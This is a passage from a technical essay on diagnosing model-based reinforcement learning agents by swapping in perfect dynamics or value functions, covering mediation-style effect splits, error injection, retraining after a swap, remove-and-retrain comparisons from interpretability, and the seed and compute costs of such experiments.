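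The next table combines these errors with the true values of the predicted end states. It illustrates how the split could work and is not a published analysis of a component swap.

| End states from | Value errors from | Estimates for A, B, C | Choice | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned dynamics | Learned dynamics | 5, 6, 4 | B | 6 |
| Perfect dynamics | Learned dynamics | 10, 6, 2 | A | 10 |
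| Learned dynamics | Perfect dynamics | 5, 6, 17 | C | 2 |
| Perfect dynamics | Perfect dynamics | 10, 6, 15 | C | 2 |

Using perfect dynamics with the old value errors raises the score from 6 to 10, a direct effect of +4. Adding the new value errors then lowers it to 2, a shift effect of −8. The two effects sum to −4, the effect of the plain swap.

The direct effect equals the gain with z patched only because the value function had no errors on the states it learned about. If it also overestimated y by 5, the natural direct effect would keep that error. The agent with perfect dynamics would then still choose B, valued at 11, over A, valued at 10, and the direct effect would be zero. Correcting all the value errors would instead give +4. Pearl calls this second kind of comparison a controlled direct effect, in which the researcher sets the mediator to a chosen level.

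Natural effects are hard to measure in medicine because no one can observe the same patient with and without the drug. A researcher with a simulator can return an agent to the same state and try both dynamics models. But the split also requires the true value of every imagined end state, and an impossible state, such as a robot inside a wall, has no true value.

### Why the order changes the split

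The researcher could also introduce the new value errors first. With learned dynamics still in place, these errors lower the score from 6 to 2, so the shift effect is −4. Switching to perfect dynamics then leaves the score at 2, so the direct effect is zero. The total is still −4, but now all of it comes from the shift.

The two orders give different results because a value error of 13 on plan C is large enough to determine the choice with either dynamics model. Once that error is present, correcting the prediction about A has no effect. If the prediction is corrected first, the score rises to 10, and the value error then lowers it by 8 points instead of 4.

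Pearl proves a general version of this relationship. The total effect is

$$\text{TE}(x,x^*)=\text{NDE}(x,x^*)-\text{NIE}(x^*,x),$$

where the last term is the indirect effect of the reverse change, from treatment to no treatment. In the three-plan example, this is $4-8=-4$. Adding the two effects of the forward change gives $4+(-4)=0$, which is wrong. In a linear system, reversing a change only flips the sign of its effect, so the two forward effects do add up to the total. A planner that picks the highest estimate is not linear.

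Published definitions also differ over the order. Researchers studying the internals of language models often copy an activation from one run into another, and *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024) surveys such work as a form of mediation analysis. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) defines the natural indirect effect with the treatment present in both terms, which would give −8 for the three-plan agent, whereas Pearl's definition gives −4. Anyone reporting a shift effect therefore has to state the order.

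Measuring the direct effect first makes more sense for diagnosing the dynamics model, because it shows what the agent would have gained from better predictions if the value errors had stayed the same. Measuring the shift effect first shows what the new value errors would have done to the original agent. Averaging both orders, as in a Shapley value, gives a direct effect of +2 and a shift effect of −6, but neither figure describes a change that a researcher could make to this agent.

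### From one decision to a whole episode

The three-plan agent makes only one decision. In a longer task, the first changed action also changes the later states, so holding a mediator at its old values becomes harder to define. *Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2023) studies a similar problem in a simulation of sepsis treatment, where an AI system recommends treatments and a clinician can override them. The researchers wanted to know how much of the effect of a different recommendation comes from the clinician's responses.

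The method compares three versions of events. The first is what actually happened. In the second, the recommendation is different, and both the AI system and the clinician respond to it. The third keeps the original recommendation and the AI system's actual later actions, but takes the clinician's actions from the second. The effect that passes through the clinician is the outcome of the third version minus the actual outcome.

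*Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) then applied a version of Pearl's formula to such cases. In one simulated failure, overriding the AI system's recommendation at step 10 would have given the patient an 82% chance of successful treatment. Of this effect, 37 percentage points came from how the clinician and the AI system would have acted afterwards, and 45 from how the patient's state would have changed. In a grid-based task, the effects of the forward change through the agents and through the states did not sum to the total, which confirms that the order matters in practice as well as in theory.

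These are the closest published uses of the split, but they divide the effect of an action rather than the effect of replacing a component. The method doesn't transfer directly, because a value error recorded at step 40 of one run may belong to a plan that doesn't exist at step 40 of another. A simpler approach is to split the effect one decision at a time. From a saved state, the researcher uses perfect dynamics for a single decision, then lets the original agent finish the episode. This misses any benefit that requires perfect dynamics throughout the episode.

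### Replacing a component by degrees

A full swap compares only the learned component with the perfect one. Graded replacement also tests versions in between while keeping everything else frozen. Suppose the planner scores each three-plan option with a weighted average of the two dynamics models' estimates. The table shows how the score changes as the perfect dynamics model gets more weight, for three possible value estimates at z.

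| Estimate for z | Score as the weight on perfect dynamics rises |
|---|---|
| 15 | 6 up to 18%, then 2 |
| 11 | 6 up to 20%, then 10 up to 50%, then 2 |
| 9 | 6 up to 20%, then 10 |

A full swap lowers the score by 4 points in each of the first two cases. But in the second, a moderately better dynamics model would raise the score by 4, so a researcher who ran only the full swap might give up on an improvement that would have helped. In the first case, even a small improvement of this kind lowers the score.

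The result depends on how the researcher builds the intermediate versions. Averaging predicted states, as Sims and colleagues did in their offline experiment, can produce states that neither model would predict. If one model predicts that a robot is to the left of a wall and the other predicts that it is to the right, the average may be inside the wall. This creates a shift that is absent at both ends of the scale. Using the simulator for a random share of the predictions avoids averaged states, although a long rollout can still mix real and imagined ones. With either method, the intermediate versions may not resemble the models that more training would produce.

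### Putting known errors into a perfect agent

Researchers can also start from an agent whose components are all perfect and add errors of a chosen size to one of them, so that no other errors can cancel or mask the effect. In the three-plan example, the perfect agent's estimates for x, y and z are 10, 6 and 2. An overestimate at z does no harm until it exceeds 8, when the agent chooses z and scores 8 points less. An overestimate at y or an underestimate at x does no harm until it exceeds 4. Errors in the opposite direction never change the choice.

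Error injection therefore measures how sensitive a perfect agent is to a particular error, which can differ from how much the learned agent would improve if that error were removed. It also assumes that the injected errors resemble the ones learned components make.

In *Not All Errors Matter*, Wang, Fan and Huang (2026) used this design to test whether the location of a dynamics model's errors matters more than their total size. In their task, an agent on an 8×8 grid has to pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal. Twelve numbers describe the state, and six of them affect the task: the positions of the agent and the key, whether the agent is carrying the key and whether the door is open. The other six describe distractions, such as a colour and a randomly moving object.

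Wang and colleagues solved the task exactly, which gave the planner a perfect value function. They built 48 dynamics models by adding random noise to the true dynamics, with separate amounts for the relevant and irrelevant numbers, and also trained seven neural networks. Their measure, decision-relevant prediction error, is

$$\text{DRPE}=\mathbb E\left[\frac1H\sum_{t=1}^{H}\sum_j w_j\,(\hat s_{t,j}-s_{t,j})^2\right],$$

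where $\hat s_{t,j}$ is the prediction for number $j$ after $t$ steps, $s_{t,j}$ is its true value and $H$ is 10. The weight $w_j$ is zero for the irrelevant numbers. For the others, it reflects how much changing that number alone changes the true value of the state. Equal weights for all twelve numbers give the total error.

Two of the noisy models had almost the same total error, 0.151 and 0.152. With the first, which had noise only on the irrelevant numbers, the agent reached the goal in 97% of episodes. With the second, which had most of its harmful noise on the relevant numbers, the agent reached the goal in 37%. The table gives the rank correlation between each measure of error and the success rate. A useful measure should have a strongly negative correlation.

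| Models | Number | Total error | Decision-relevant error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 55 | −0.25 | −0.84 |
| True dynamics with added noise | 48 | −0.32 | −0.98 |
| Learned | 7 | +0.43 | +0.43 |

The result for the noisy models follows partly from the design. The planner's value function ignores the six irrelevant numbers, so noise there could not have affected its choices. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that decisions depend on decision-relevant information by definition. The experiment is more useful for showing how misleading total error can be and how success declines as noise grows. The planner rounds positions to the nearest cell, so, as in the three-plan example, an error matters only once it is large enough to change a choice. Noise of up to a tenth of a cell did no harm, but success fell to 85% at a fifth of a cell and to 37% at about a third.

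The relevant numbers depend on the task. In a second task, the colour determined which of two goals was safe. Noise on the colour, which had done no harm in the first task, lowered success from 97% to 82%, while noise on a number that was irrelevant to the second task still had no effect. Researchers also need to identify the relevant numbers correctly. When Wang and colleagues wrongly included the colour in the first task, the correlation for the noisy models weakened from −0.98 to −0.45. When they estimated the weights from data, the measure did no better than total error.

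An alternative is to compare the true value of the predicted state with the true value of the real one. This comparison also reached a correlation of −0.98 for the noisy models. It requires an exact value function, which a researcher who plans to use a value function oracle already has.

Neither total error nor decision-relevant error ranked the seven learned models reliably. The model with the lowest decision-relevant error, 0.011, succeeded in only 4% of episodes. Its training had ignored errors on the irrelevant numbers, but the network still took those numbers as inputs. When it predicted several steps ahead, its bad predictions of those numbers became unfamiliar inputs, so the query distribution shifted within a single component.

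Another network was trained only on random moves, in which the agent rarely picked up the key. Its average error in predicting whether the agent was carrying the key was slightly lower than that of a network trained on more varied data. But at the moment of pickup it predicted 0.19, and the planner treated the key as carried only at 0.5 or above. The planner therefore predicted that every plan through the door would fail, and the agent never reached the goal.

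Wang and colleagues measured prediction errors on random actions for the noisy models and on a mixture of random and expert actions for the learned ones, rather than on the actions the planner evaluated. This matters little for the noisy models, because the added noise has the same size in every state. But a learned model's errors vary from state to state, so for a real agent, the measure would have to use the states and actions in the planner's query log, with extra weight on rare events, such as picking up the key, that determine which plan the planner chooses.

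## Retraining the other components after the swap

A designer deciding whether to build a better dynamics model may care less about the existing agent than about a future one whose value function and policy would be trained with that model. Retraining the other components after the swap estimates how well this future agent would do. It doesn't explain why the existing agent fails, because retraining turns it into a different agent.

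### The adaptation gap

Let $J_{\text{re}}(m^*)$ be the score after the other components have retrained around perfect dynamics. The adaptation gap is the retrained score minus the frozen-swap score:

$$G=J_{\text{re}}(m^*)-J(m^*,\hat v).$$

In the three-plan example, the agent scores 2 after the frozen swap and can reach 10 after retraining, so the gap $G$ is 8. The frozen swap changes the original agent's score by $\Delta_m=-4$, so the retrained agent's gain over the original is $\Delta_m+G=-4+8=4$.

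If retraining makes the value function as useful as an oracle, the gap equals $J(m^*,v^*)-J(m^*,\hat v)$, which is $\Delta_v+I$, or $0+8$ here. A large gap can then reveal an interaction even when no perfect value function is available. A small gap is ambiguous because the other components may have needed no correction, or retraining may have failed to correct them, as when Sims and colleagues' offline agents collapsed despite training on exact dynamics. Retraining also failed to fix some of Wu and colleagues' car detectors after an upstream improvement.

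The original agent should get the same amount of extra training, or we will attribute the benefit of longer training to the oracle. In the three-plan example, this control changes nothing because the agent with learned dynamics keeps choosing B and never collects the experience that would correct its prediction about A.

### Old data, new data and joint training

Retraining usually changes the data as well as the components. A researcher can retrain the value function on the original recordings, let the swapped agent collect new experience, or train everything together from the start. *Evaluating model-based planning and planner amortization for continuous control* (2021) describes joint training in which the dynamics model learns from scratch alongside the policy. If an oracle replaces the dynamics model, only the remaining components learn together.

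The three-plan agent shows how much the choice can matter. Suppose the jointly trained agent starts with the same value estimate for all three end states, always executes the plan with the highest estimate, and corrects a state's estimate after visiting it.

| How the value function trains, with perfect dynamics | Final choice | Score | Adaptation gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | C | 2 | none |
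| Further training on the old recordings | C | 2 | 0 |
| Further training on new experience | A | 10 | 8 |
| From scratch, all values starting at 20 | A | 10 | 8 |
| From scratch, all values starting at 0, B tried first | B | 6 | 4 |

The old recordings don't contain z, so training on them can't correct its value. A new network trained on them could give z almost any value. In the last row, the agent learns that B is worth 6, still values the others at 0, and never tries A.

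To separate the effect of the new data from that of the new dynamics, a researcher can also train the original agent's value function on the experience that the swapped agent collected. In this example, the original agent would learn the correct value of z, but its dynamics model would still never predict z. It would keep choosing B and scoring 6, so the new data help only when combined with perfect dynamics.

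### Perfect dynamics in value expansion

Palenicek, Lutter and colleagues (2023), in *Diminishing Return of Value Expansion Methods in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, ran a large retrained swap. They started from soft actor-critic (SAC), an agent that learns a value function and a policy without a dynamics model. They then added a model that simulates $H$ steps to improve the estimate of an action's value. Leaving out a bonus for varied actions, the estimate is

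$$Q^H(s,a)=r_0+\sum_{t=1}^{H-1}\gamma^t r_t+\gamma^H V(s_H).$$

Critic expansion uses this estimate as a training target for the value function. Actor expansion uses it to improve the policy by calculating how small changes in the policy would change the simulated return. At $H=0$, both reduce to ordinary SAC.

The trained agent acts from its policy and no longer uses the dynamics model. A frozen swap would therefore not change its score, so the adaptation gap equals the entire gain from perfect dynamics.

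Palenicek and colleagues compared the true simulator with a learned ensemble of five networks on five control tasks: balancing a pendulum, swinging up a pole on a cart, and moving three simulated bodies called Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah. They tested horizons of 0, 1, 3, 5, 10, 20 and 30 steps, with nine random seeds for each setting. Nearly all versions reached their best performance by a horizon of five. Learning curves were very similar with the true simulator and the learned ensemble, and they concluded that "the bottleneck lies elsewhere".

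The extended version, *Diminishing Return of Value Expansion Methods* (Palenicek, Lutter and colleagues, December 2024), found a somewhat larger benefit. Across tasks combined, critic expansion with perfect dynamics reached a final score up to about 20% higher than with learned dynamics or with no model. Actor expansion gained nothing in final score, and it learned slightly faster with the learned model. The paper also added four small video games, in which critic expansion with perfect dynamics did no better than the same agent without a model. Those games had no learned-dynamics condition, so they test only whether simulated steps help and can't show whether model errors hurt.

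Retrace, a method that uses several steps of recorded experience instead of simulated ones, performed about as well as critic expansion with learned dynamics. At a horizon of five, it ran up to 15 times faster.

### Is the bottleneck really elsewhere?

The experiments directly support the conclusion that, for these agents and tasks, better dynamics models alone would bring modest gains at most. The bottleneck claim goes further, because it implies that something other than the dynamics model limits the score.

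Palenicek and colleagues looked for that other cause. Longer simulated paths increased the variance of the value targets by orders of magnitude. To remove this variance, they repeated the experiments with a policy that always takes the same action in a given state. They also averaged 30 simulated paths per target for critic expansion and 10 for actor expansion. The pattern remained in both cases. Changing the discount factor made no difference either, though they tested this only on the pendulum.

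Masking is a plausible explanation for actor expansion. Its training signal passes backwards through every simulated step and can grow uncontrollably. On HalfCheetah, this happened at horizons of 3 or more with the true simulator, but only at 20 or more with the learned model. Between those horizons, swapping in the true simulator made the predictions accurate but the training signal unstable, so a zero gain there can't show that prediction errors were harmless. One could instead take the simulated states from the true simulator and use the learned model only to calculate how the policy should change.

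For critic expansion, there is some evidence against masking. The average value target was nearly the same at every horizon, which suggests that the ordinary value function was already accurate on average and that perfect dynamics had little to correct. But Palenicek and colleagues measured this along a single SAC training run for each task, and a value function that is accurate on average can still have errors that matter for particular choices. A stronger test would also give the agent a perfect value target. If both repairs together helped much more than either alone, the dynamics errors would matter.

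A ceiling on scores may also explain part of the small gain in final score. The combined score includes easy tasks, where an agent that already earns close to the maximum can't gain much from any repair. Learning speed is less affected by this ceiling. Critic expansion with perfect dynamics did learn faster, but the benefit levelled off quickly as the horizon grew, so the ceiling doesn't explain why longer perfect rollouts stopped helping.

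The learned models may also have been unusually good. They were trained on the agent's recent behaviour, and the simulated paths followed its current policy, so the states the models received should have resembled their training data. The result may not carry over to tasks whose dynamics are harder to learn.

Agents that train on imagined transitions as if they were real do not always benefit from perfect dynamics, as the offline collapse shows. Palenicek and colleagues excluded such agents because they considered the benefit obvious.

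### Planning with true dynamics and nothing to retrain

*Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents* (Lutter, Hasenclever and colleagues, 2021) avoids retraining by using an agent with no value function or policy. A planner simulates many action sequences, each 0.25 to 1.25 seconds long, and scores them by their rewards alone. The dynamics models learn from a fixed set of 500 episodes per task, taken from five stages of another agent's training. This design isolates the dynamics model better than most, because errors in a learned value estimate can't affect the planner's choices.

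Planning with the learned models succeeded on four of the five tasks, and Lutter and colleagues describe the rewards as only slightly below those from the true simulator. The scores for a simulated walker are less uniform. Each score is an average out of a possible 1,000, and each model trained on data from the task in its row.

| Task | True simulator | Models predicting one next state | Models predicting a distribution |
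|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 967.6 | 897.8 | 690.0 |
| Walk | 920.9 | 869.0 | 750.2 |
| Run | 590.4 | 464.6 | 158.0 |

With the better type of model, the score is 6% lower than with the true simulator on walking and 21% lower on running. Model errors can matter more on the harder task, so an average over easy tasks can understate their effect.

Every learned model failed on the fifth task, controlling a humanoid. The planner found action sequences that the models predicted would make the humanoid float in midair. Palenicek and colleagues did not test a humanoid, so their conclusion may not apply to tasks like this one. Learned models have improved since 2021, and TD-MPC2 now plans for simulated humanoids, though only three steps ahead.

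The planner in this experiment had no learned parameters, but it did have settings, which Lutter and colleagues tuned on the true simulator and kept fixed for the learned models. The comparison is therefore more like adding errors to a perfect agent than repairing a learned one. Tuning the settings for the learned models might have reduced the difference.

### Training values and planners around a frozen world model

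The reverse design keeps the faulty dynamics model and retrains everything around it. If the score rises sharply, an agent can do much better without better predictions. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* applies this design to two types of dynamics model, LeWM and PLDM. It trains a value function to estimate the number of steps to a goal, and a planner, RP1, that repeatedly revises a plan using the estimated value and its gradient.

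The table gives success rates in percent. The first two columns use the same sampling planner, which scores plans either by their distance from the goal in latent space or by the learned value function.

| Task and frozen model | Sampling planner, distance | Sampling planner, learned value | RP1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving between rooms, LeWM | 13.3 | 73.0 | 99.3 |
| Moving between rooms, PLDM | 52.0 | 49.3 | 94.0 |
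| Reaching with an arm, LeWM | 98.7 | 88.0 | 100.0 |
| Reaching with an arm, PLDM | 96.7 | 75.3 | 99.3 |
| Placing a cube, LeWM | 74.0 | 80.0 | 92.7 |
| Placing a cube, PLDM | 62.7 | 75.3 | 85.3 |

(The room task puts the goal 100 steps away, the others 25. The reaching results use the looser of two tolerances.)

In the first row, success rises by 86 percentage points with the same dynamics model, so the system didn't need a better dynamics model to avoid most of its failures. On the reaching task, installing the learned value function lowered the sampling planner's success, but RP1, which had trained with a learned value function, succeeded almost every time. The apparent adaptation gap is 12 points for LeWM and 24 for PLDM, but this isn't a clean measurement because RP1 is a different kind of planner, not a retrained version of the sampling planner.

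A frozen dynamics model can also cause failures even when the planner's success rate is high. The researchers examined RP1's remaining failures on the cube task and found that LeWM predicted the cube would attach to the arm after a missed grasp. RP1 could exploit this error because it was trained through the frozen model. The researchers then trained the dynamics models further on RP1's own episodes and retrained RP1. Success rose from 92.7% to 95.0% with LeWM and from 85.3% to 93.3% with PLDM. The improvement with PLDM is larger than it looks because an arm that does nothing succeeds in 56% of these episodes.

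These later gains measure what better dynamics added after the planner and value function had improved. Repairing the dynamics first might have produced a different gain.

### What retraining lets a system make up for

Researchers who study which parts of an image matter to a classifier must also choose between testing a frozen model and retraining it. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) proposed remove-and-retrain in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They replaced selected pixels with an average colour in both the training and test images, then trained a new classifier on the altered training set.

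A classifier that identified 76.68% of full images correctly fell to 0.5% when the researchers removed a random 90% of each image's pixels. New classifiers trained on the altered images reached 63.53%. Retraining therefore recovered 63 of the 76 points lost, which shows that the frozen classifier had failed mainly because the altered images looked unlike anything in its training data, rather than because the missing pixels held information it needed.

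It would be a mistake to conclude that retraining always gives the truer answer. Hooker and colleagues also built a small artificial dataset with 16 inputs,

$$x_i=\tfrac{1}{10}a_i z+d_i\eta+\tfrac{1}{10}\epsilon_i,$$

in which the task is to tell whether $z$ is positive and $a_i$ is nonzero for only four inputs. Removing the other twelve quickly harmed a frozen linear model but not a retrained one. Hooker and colleagues treat the frozen result as misleading, since those twelve inputs contain no information about $z$. However, all 16 inputs share the noise $\eta$, so the fitted model can use the twelve to estimate that noise and subtract it. The original model did rely on them. The retrained model could manage without them, because the four informative inputs are enough to cancel most of the noise among themselves.

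The two tests measure different things. As *NormLime* (2019) explains, retraining measures how important an input is to the prediction task, not how much one trained model relies on it. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained model is not the original and that, if several inputs carry the same information, accuracy may not fall until all of them are removed.

Later critics found more ways that retraining can hide what the original model used. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, argue that a retrained classifier learns from leftover information the original ignored, which makes the removed information look less important than it was. According to *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024), the new classifier can even learn from the pattern of missing pixels. A bird-shaped hole, for example, would reveal that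 the picture had contained a bird.

Agents can compensate in similar ways. An agent trained with a poor dynamics model may learn a policy that needs little planning. If a second agent, trained with perfect dynamics, scores only slightly higher, the difference measures the harm that remained after the first agent adapted to its model's errors, not how heavily the first agent uses the model. A policy trained with a simulator that contains hidden facts can also learn to depend on them, just as a classifier can learn from the hole in the picture.

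*Machine Learning for Event Reconstruction in Imaging Atmospheric Cherenkov Telescopes* (2026) notes that a model retrained without an input never has to handle unfamiliar data as a result of the removal. This holds for a classifier because the researcher fixes the altered dataset before training begins. It doesn't carry over to an agent, whose policy and planner change which states the value function receives throughout training. Retraining an agent can therefore create new unfamiliar queries while it corrects the old ones.

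How much retraining a system needs also depends on how it handles the change. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) compared a conventional image network with a vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches and can leave some out. Training with half the patches missing greatly changed how the conventional network responded to missing regions, but hardly changed the transformer's responses. A component swap that never produces unfamiliar inputs should likewise need little retraining.

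As a compromise, Cai and colleagues propose freezing the model's hidden layers and retraining only the final layer, which assigns labels. With a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training passes, this is about 100 times faster than full retraining. The equivalent for an agent would be to retrain only the last layer of the value function, which might correct an overestimate at z without letting the agent learn an entirely new way to solve the task.

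### Seeds and cost

Retraining after the swap means comparing separately trained agents, so luck in training adds noise. If the scores of independently trained agents have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the difference between two averages over $n$ seeds each has a standard error of $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$. With $\sigma=10$ points and nine seeds for each version, the 95% interval extends about 10 points either way. Narrowing it to 4 points either way would take about 50 seeds for each version.

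A frozen swap tests the same trained agents before and after the swap, so their scores can be compared in pairs. If the paired scores have a correlation of 0.8, nine agents give an interval for the difference of about 5 points either way. Researchers can keep part of the advantage of pairing by retraining both versions from the same saved agent instead of from scratch.

Researchers should also look at each seed's score separately. In the three-plan example, agents that learn from scratch can settle at a score of 10 or 6, depending on their initial estimates. If half settle at each, the average is 8, a score that no agent gets. Running more seeds would make that average more precise, but it still wouldn't show that some agents never discover plan A.

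Retraining can require substantial computation. Palenicek and colleagues report these training times for one run on Hopper or Walker2d with the true simulator, using a single A100 graphics processor.

| Horizon | Critic expansion | Actor expansion | Retrace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 minutes | 20 minutes | 20 minutes |
| 5 | 5.5 hours | 55 hours | 23 minutes |
| 30 | 30.3 hours | 278 hours | 40 minutes |

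At those rates, nine full seeds of actor expansion at a horizon of 30 would take about 2,500 hours for one task. Choosing when to stop training takes more time. RP1 trained its planner without new interaction, but used 43,200 simulator episodes to choose among saved versions for each combination of task, goal distance and dynamics model. It reported results on separate episodes so that lucky scores during selection would not inflate the final ones.

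Retraining only the candidates that pass a frozen test saves computation. *FORTE* (Arun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest follows this order when removing inputs from its recommendation models. Frozen tests screen the inputs every day, the candidates that pass go on to retraining, which typically takes days, and a live test then runs for several weeks. For one search model, the researchers considered removing 32, 48 or 59 inputs. All three looked harmless in the frozen and retrained tests, but removing 59 failed the live test, and Pinterest chose to remove 48.

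This order is risky for oracle swaps, because a component that fails a frozen test can still help after retraining. In the three-plan example, the swap loses 4 points with the other components frozen, so an investigator would stop before retraining could show a gain of 4. Patching the value at the winning plan's end state is a better screen, because it shows the same 4-point gain without retraining.
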